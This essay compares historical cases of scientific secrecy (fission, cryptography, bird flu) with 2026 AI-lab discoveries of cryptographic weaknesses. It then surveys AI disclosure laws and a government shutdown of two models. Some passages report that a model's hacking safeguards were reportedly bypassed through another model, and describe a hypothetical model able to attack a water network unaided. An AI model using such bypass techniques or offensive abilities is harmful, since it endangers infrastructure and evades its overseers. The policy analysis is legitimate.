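In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a review committee under the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked authors to postpone any that might help somebody build a weapon. The committee had no legal power over authors, but authors needed the editors to publish their work. Authors also kept their credit, because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and printed it after the war. The first reports on plutonium, written in 1941, appeared in 1946.

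The war made voluntary secrecy much easier. Germany had occupied Paris by the summer of 1940, and Halban and Kowarski had fled to Britain, so most of the remaining researchers outside Germany had a common enemy. The US government soon took over the work and could impose secrecy itself, so the voluntary system had to last only a year or two.

Withholding a detail may also have mattered when rivals already knew the main idea. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German researchers wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

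#### What Flerov noticed

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped make two years earlier. He found none, and noticed that the best-known American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

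Soviet spies had already sent home reports on the British project, so the letter probably wasn't decisive. Still, Flerov had worked out the most important fact from a library. Censors could make such a gap in publications less obvious by letting harmless papers through, but experts would still notice if the leading researchers stopped publishing.

### Cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s

Governments did most of the serious research on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. It lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. A year later, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical version still widely used today. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would help other governments protect their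 messages.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that publishing cryptography research might break export-control rules. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman took advice from Stanford's lawyers and still presented the research at an IEEE meeting that October. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after protests.

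The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried cooperation. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but couldn't require them. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he thought the agency hadn't shown enough harm to justify any restraint. Some researchers sent in papers, and others ignored the scheme.

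Even when an author's employer agreed to withhold a paper, someone else could publish it. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request to hold back a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online. This is a simple case of the unilateralist's curse, because one person who had a copy and thought publication was right was enough to make the paper public.

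#### Secrets inside institutions

Some cryptographic secrets kept by a few people inside a company or an agency lasted much longer. By 1974 IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. They designed the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. Four years later, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the company had already known about it.

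That secret lasted about 16 years, but another lasted only four. Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, invented an equivalent of the RSA encryption method in 1973, and a team at MIT reinvented and published it in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997, so for 20 years the public had the idea without knowing who had invented it first.

In both the IBM case and the 2026 one, a company and a government knew of an attack that most cryptographers didn't know about. The US standard protected its users against the attack, but they weren't told how. Designers of other ciphers weren't told about the attack either, and some of their ciphers turned out to be vulnerable to it.

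### Bird flu, 2011–12

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

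In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board couldn't order this. The journals agreed to wait, but they wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also paused such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year.

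The agreement to wait held, but the plan to redact the papers failed. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for, and the government had no practical way to give unclassified research to some foreign scientists while keeping it from others. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The authors also revised their papers, and Fouchier clarified that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

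On 30 March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted one in April. Both papers were out by the end of June.

Redaction could have protected only the methods, because Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011. It also required someone to decide, quickly and legally, who should see the full papers. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier for biology tests, which lets labs share some results only with trusted experts, would need a similar list of approved readers.

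### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

#### What Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme for checking who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many of today's codes. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from an estimated 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

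The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had been weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far from practical, because an attacker would first have to choose 2^105 messages and get the victim to encrypt them.

Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could follow the ordinary rules for disclosing software flaws. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published both papers in full on 28 July, with code that demonstrated the HAWK attack. The designers could restore HAWK's security by doubling the size of its keys, but that would make it much less appealing.

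Each attack cost about $100,000 to develop, which is cheap for a result that experts had missed in years of review. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic suggested that researchers consider what to do if a model finds a weakness with immediate consequences.

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

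On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" to sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers.

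Neither notice named the companies or the affected methods. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight technology companies that backed the upgrade, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

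Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack described in that research impractical. According to the joint statement, the lattice papers are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses.

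#### How serious are the weaknesses?

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Cryptographers often call a cipher "broken" when any attack takes less work than the designers intended, but an outsider who hears the word may imagine that criminals can already read their messages.

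For example, the best ordinary attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for secure websites, should take about 2^128 steps. Suppose a new attack takes only 2^100. A cryptographer could call the curve broken, but a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry out the attack. If somebody then found another improvement as large as the one for the smallest HAWK, the same computer would need about five hours. These figures are invented, because nobody has published the real ones, but they show how an impractical attack can justify an urgent upgrade.

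The upgrade is also urgent because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the upgrade takes *y* years, and attackers can break the old encryption after *z* years, then some data will be exposed when:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, its upgrade takes three years, and attackers need ten years to break its current encryption. Records encrypted just before the upgrade finishes could be exposed for 20 + 3 − 10 = 13 years. Keeping the method secret may lengthen the attackers' ten years, and warning the hospital may shorten the upgrade. The labs and the government tried to do both, so they announced the weaknesses without describing them.

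#### Did the two labs find the same thing?

The joint statement does not make clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. By that account, Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November.

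"Replicate" could mean that OpenAI found the weakness without help, which would fit the companies' claim that they worked separately, or that OpenAI heard something and knew where to look. If OpenAI had no hint, a rival rediscovered a major result in perhaps a month or two, and others may soon do the same. A hint would make the short gap less alarming, but it would also show how much rivals can learn from hearing only that a result exists. The companies are withholding the exact timelines, which would help to settle this.

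The companies may have good reason to withhold the dates, since other labs could learn from them how quickly models of a certain strength find such weaknesses. The dates could also reveal an awkward delay before the companies told the government. Outsiders can't check the claim that the companies reported promptly without the dates.

#### Did the NSA ask the labs to stop?

The joint statement doesn't mention a pause in research, but several news organisations reported one. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the first detailed account of the NSA's request. Geo News published a later Reuters story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) and *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) report the NSA's response.

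| Account | Labs involved | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 3 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | The NSA asked them to pause and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with it |
| Axios, 6 December | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google | The administration asked for a pause, but it is unclear whether all three complied |
| Reuters, 7 December | All three | All three paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November |
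| NSA, 8 December | None named | The agency isn't slowing AI and is working with the labs against foreign threats |

The three press accounts agree that the government asked for a pause, but they rely on unnamed sources, who may be some of the same people, so they don't count as independent confirmations. The NSA's response doesn't clearly contradict them, because an agency could ask for a pause in code-breaking research without slowing AI in general.

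Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". He probably would not have volunteered this if the government had asked for nothing. The labs may also have stopped most of the work while a small team continued, in which case people could honestly disagree about whether the labs had paused.

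The accounts also differ on when the government got involved. Axios reports that the private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic was already sharing its July papers with officials. The Times account dates the weakness in elliptic curves to October at the latest. The early talks may therefore have been about the labs' rapid progress in general rather than that weakness.

#### What outsiders worked out

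Soon after the notices of 2 December, experts began looking for clues to the hidden discovery. The NSA had published guidance on which encryption methods to remove. Some of them are widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, studied the list and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

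Others added hints. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the government or the labs had briefed Cloudflare and advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described P-256, a common elliptic curve, as broken in the cryptographers' sense. The New York Times named elliptic curves five days after the government's announcement.

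Unlike Flerov, who had noticed that papers were missing, Valsorda had a list of methods to avoid. It is hard to tell people what to replace without showing attackers where to look. Academic cryptographers' silence also made the affair look more serious. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to those details if they speak.

Attackers still don't have the method, which would be much more useful to them than the name of the target. But defenders had little information beyond rumours. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in value.

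### Should the research continue?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, *Fortune*, 4 December). If American labs stop, a foreign group may find the next weakness first, and people who could have repaired it won't know about it. Cryptographers also trust a code largely because many capable people have tried and failed to break it.

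The joint statement cites Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, but both companies had reportedly already paused such research. One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

The best argument for a pause is that no one can steal a result that a lab hasn't produced. Officials fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. But a pause mainly harms defenders if Chinese researchers would soon find the weakness themselves. It could be worthwhile if they would need years and the labs' security is poor. OpenAI reportedly matched Anthropic quickly, which supports Goldwasser's side, though OpenAI has better models than most potential adversaries.

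#### Who gets to know

Critics also object that two companies and one government now hold knowledge that others need. Banks, hospitals and governments worldwide use the same few encryption methods. Soghoian complains that NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards, named no affected methods in its 3 December statement, and says that many cryptographers distrust the NSA. The NSA also breaks codes, so it can benefit when other people's encryption is weak.

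In this case, however, the NSA told people to upgrade, which would make its own spying harder. The knowledge had also spread a little further than the objection suggests. British officials confirmed that the undisclosed discovery existed, and Cloudflare had received its briefing. But maintainers of free cryptographic software, such as Valsorda, apparently had to guess.

An organisation can install post-quantum encryption without access to the attack, but it needs to know what to replace first, especially if it has thousands of old systems and can upgrade only a few each month. Soghoian worries about a rushed version of the year 2000 repairs, in which companies fixed date errors in their software after years of planning. A hasty change could knock out important systems even if nobody attacks them.

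The companies and the government could have reduced this problem by naming the affected methods and withholding only the attack. Capable attackers could guess the target from the guidance anyway, so the secrecy seems to have hurt ordinary defenders more than attackers. The argument for waiting until large companies had started to upgrade was reasonable, but it became much weaker once the government announced that something was wrong.

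The concentration of knowledge may also get worse. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for AI staff who do sensitive work and a right to see important code-breaking results first. It is unclear what legal power the agency would use. If the measures were adopted, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research.

### Why some secrets lasted

The table compares the four cases, with fission split in two because the outcome changed so much within a year.

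| Case | Groups with the result | Ease of replication | Fix | Enforcer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | At least three | Easy for a good physics laboratory | None | None | The French published within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 onwards | Several, mostly Allied | Fairly easy at first, then very expensive | None | Journal editors, then governments | Details stayed out of the journals, but Flerov noticed |
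| Cryptography, 1980s | Many small groups | Easy for experts | Mostly not applicable, since much of the work was on stronger codes | None for the voluntary scheme | Research continued in public |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Two | Feasible for skilled virologists | Partial, through vaccines and antiviral drugs | Journals cooperated, but the board could only advise | Full publication after a delay |
| Cryptography, 2026 | At least two | Probably needs a leading model and a lot of computing power | Post-quantum encryption, which takes years to install and can't protect recorded messages | The NSA, with unclear powers | Methods still secret in early December, target largely known |

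Having someone to enforce secrecy seems to have made the biggest difference for fission research. The scientific community couldn't agree to withhold results in 1939, but it accepted delays in 1940, once journal editors could hold papers back. The war had also changed scientists' motives, so the committee doesn't deserve all the credit. The NSA may have similar influence over American labs, but it can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing.

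Even a small number of groups may not keep a result quiet. Only two teams had the flu results and both agreed to wait, but the arrangement ended because other people needed the details. The 2026 findings are easier to withhold in this respect, since a bank can replace its encryption without seeing the attack.

When a fix exists, the secret also has to last only until people have applied it. Each month of silence in 2026 gives organisations time to replace weak encryption, whereas physicists in 1940 could not make uranium safe by waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organisations have less money and fewer specialists, so they will probably take longer.

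The main reason to doubt that the secret will last that long is that others could easily replicate the finding. Open-weight models have recently matched closed models' hacking abilities after four to seven months. If the same lag applied to code-breaking and started in October 2026, then sometime between February and May 2027 anyone could download a model capable of finding the weakness. That estimate is probably too early, because the lag is measured from a model's release and the labs found these weaknesses with unreleased models. A foreign lab's own unreleased model could find the weakness sooner.

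## How much of this disclosure does the law now require?

California requires the largest AI labs to publish a safety framework and to summarise their tests for catastrophic risks whenever they release a new model. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add outside audits in 2028. The European Union also requires labs to assess such risks, but most of the detail goes to regulators rather than the public. A lab can still legally keep a dangerous model secret from the public if only its own staff use it. The US government learns about some models earlier through voluntary testing. In June 2026 it forced two of them offline without using any of these laws.

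### Promises before the laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine others joined later. One commitment, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", with no deadline. Some people therefore argued that Google hadn't broken its commitment by publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, but for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

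*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with good security that it never described would also have lost marks, so the scores show how well outsiders could check the commitments rather than how well companies kept them.

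At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more signed later. The companies could leave out details that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, so at least eight of the 20 were ten months late.

### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A computer doing 10^18 operations a second would take about three years to reach that number. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

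All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or certain crimes, including cyberattacks, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight.

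The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories normally give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to help assess or reduce the risks. European regulators can therefore learn more than California's, although EU law guarantees the public less information than California's law does.

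| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; summary of risk tests by the time of release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed |
| Sent only to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
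| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Allowed redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

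In the three states, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the laws require only "summaries" of risk tests and their results, so developers could probably still legally omit the details of method that McCaslin and colleagues found missing from labs' reports.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This applies to statements that overstate the risk as well as those that understate it, so a lab that invented a danger to advertise its model could break the law. A prosecutor would have to show that the danger wasn't real.

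Under the state laws, a limited release usually counts as deployment. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer running a programme such as Project Glasswing would therefore normally have to publish a report, even if the public never got the model. Some partners used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before its system card was published. California's law would allow this only if they were mainly evaluating the model, which they may well have been.

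#### Audits and fines

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026). From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an auditor every year, give that auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy. The audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own framework. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the capability tests, so a company could pass by running a weak test as it had promised.

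The American fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas an EU fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $600 million. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would also damage a lab's reputation, and that damage may do more than the fine to deter labs from staying silent.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the lab

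In the earlier water-utility case, a lab finds that its new model can take over an industrial network unaided. Suppose the lab discovers this on 5 January 2027, lets only its own staff use the model, and has no plans to release it.

The finding probably falls within the state laws, because an attack on a water supply could injure more than 50 people and the model can act alone. A model that only wrote attack code for a human hacker might not be covered, since the laws' hacking clause applies to cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The laws also cover models that give a person expert-level help with biological weapons.

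| Law | What the lab must tell the public about the finding | What it must tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | A summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, sent to the Office of Emergency Services on the usual schedule |
| New York | Nothing | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Nothing directly, though an auditor may later see the assessment | The same, to the state's emergency management agency |
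| EU | Nothing | Probably nothing until the lab prepares to sell the model in Europe |
| US federal rules | Nothing | Nothing, unless the lab has agreed to share it |

By default, labs must send the state summaries every three months. If the lab sent its last one on 1 January, officials might not hear about the model until 1 April, 86 days after the discovery. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any change. A lab that concluded the risk was low would still have to send a summary of that assessment, but the summary might include little about the test behind it.

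Officials must keep the summary confidential, and no state law requires them to warn water companies. New York's office may share the summary with other government bodies, such as CISA. The laws in California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports but don't mention these summaries, so an official there might hesitate to share one.

The shorter deadlines for incidents don't apply, because no incident has occurred yet. Even if somebody stole the model, the theft would generally count as a "critical safety incident" under the state laws only after it led to death, injury or catastrophic damage. This seems a serious omission, since defenders most need a warning between the theft and the first attack. The EU Code is stricter for the models it covers, giving signatories five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights.

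California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not if they report it to journalists. New York's act has no equivalent section.

The EU's requirements are less certain than the American ones. The EU Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A lab whose staff used the model only for research could argue that the Act's main duties didn't yet apply. That argument would be weaker if the lab's internal use were essential to a service it sold in Europe.

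### How the US government shut off two models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for testing models. Agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the NSA administers the benchmarks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The order states that its section on the scheme doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

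Ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check customers' nationality in real time.

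The administration and Anthropic described the danger very differently. The administration said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking abilities through Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that Amazon's technique identified some software flaws and produced one demonstration of an attack, which eight other models could reproduce. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts.

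On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises.

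In effect, one company, Anthropic, acquired new duties to disclose information to the government, and the terms became public because reporters saw a letter. Anthropic later offered early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. OpenAI hadn't received such an order, but it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

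#### Fast but secret

Speed is the best argument for this kind of control. The order took effect three days after the models came out, before anyone had to prove in court that a law had been broken. Companies don't have to comply with New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, until January 2027. A model with a dangerous flaw in its safeguards could do a lot of harm in that time, and publishing the details of the flaw would help attackers.

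But the government was much quicker to impose the restriction than to resolve it. On 23 June, Axios reported that officials were still debating how to release the models. Meanwhile, defenders had lost tools they could have used to find software flaws. Alex Stamos suggested that Chinese military hackers were "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting one another off.

The secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the June executive order entitles developers to their test results only "as appropriate", sets no deadline for a response, and gives them few ways to challenge a decision that their model is covered. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, because a lab that knew them could train its model to get a reassuring score. They have less reason to hide the standard a model must meet or how long a decision will take.

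### Does the law spread one lab's practice?

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. The companies at the Seoul summit then promised to write their own, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. The California Legislature wrote in the law that the frameworks were an "industry best practice" that the major developers had "already voluntarily established", but that not all developers were reporting enough. New York's law repeats the passage almost word for word.

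Other duties also come from labs' existing practices. The laws require developers to describe how they set capability thresholds, as labs' frameworks already did, and they accept a system card in place of a separate report. A lab that published both a framework and system cards before the laws could comply with fairly little extra work.

The law may also have influenced the labs. California required reasons for redactions in September 2025, before Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, which explain what the company has removed. Illinois's audits go beyond what labs were already doing, so legislators haven't simply copied company policy.

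The states have also copied one another. Governor Gavin Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled on both states' laws. Audits could spread next, since a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have government-licensed organisations audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

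The state laws require disclosure, but none requires a lab to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, unless the lab's own framework promises such restraint. A large developer must comply with its framework or risk a fine, so a voluntary promise to delay a dangerous model can become binding. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

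A lab whose framework says "we will not release such a model" takes on a legal risk that a lab with a vaguer framework avoids, which gives labs a reason to promise less. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for the frameworks, but the state laws mostly list topics to cover and let labs decide what to do about them.

#### Who writes the rules?

If legislators copy the leading labs' documents, those labs partly write the rules for their rivals. A newcomer must then produce paperwork designed around the leaders' tests and committees, even if it doesn't suit the newcomer's models. Companies can also lobby to weaken the rules. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, New York's final text was less demanding than the version its legislature first passed. A later amendment cut the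 maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an audit requirement in the original bill was also dropped.

Something similar may happen with jailbreaks. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to find. Anthropic hopes the work will become a basis for industry-wide rules. These companies know the subject well, but they would be helping to decide when the government should worry about their own products.

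Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often at their competitors' expense.

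Sacks's charge is plausible for the risk assessments and outside testing, because Anthropic already does both and a smaller rival would have to start from scratch. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would first slow the lab with the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the leaders. After the June shutdown, Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial reason to want clear rules.

A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would spare small rivals most of the cost, but it would also exempt a small lab with a dangerous model from most of the requirements. Under California's law, such a lab could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and have to disclose only basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses. If the lab had trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have to disclose anything. The California Legislature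 concedes that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law.
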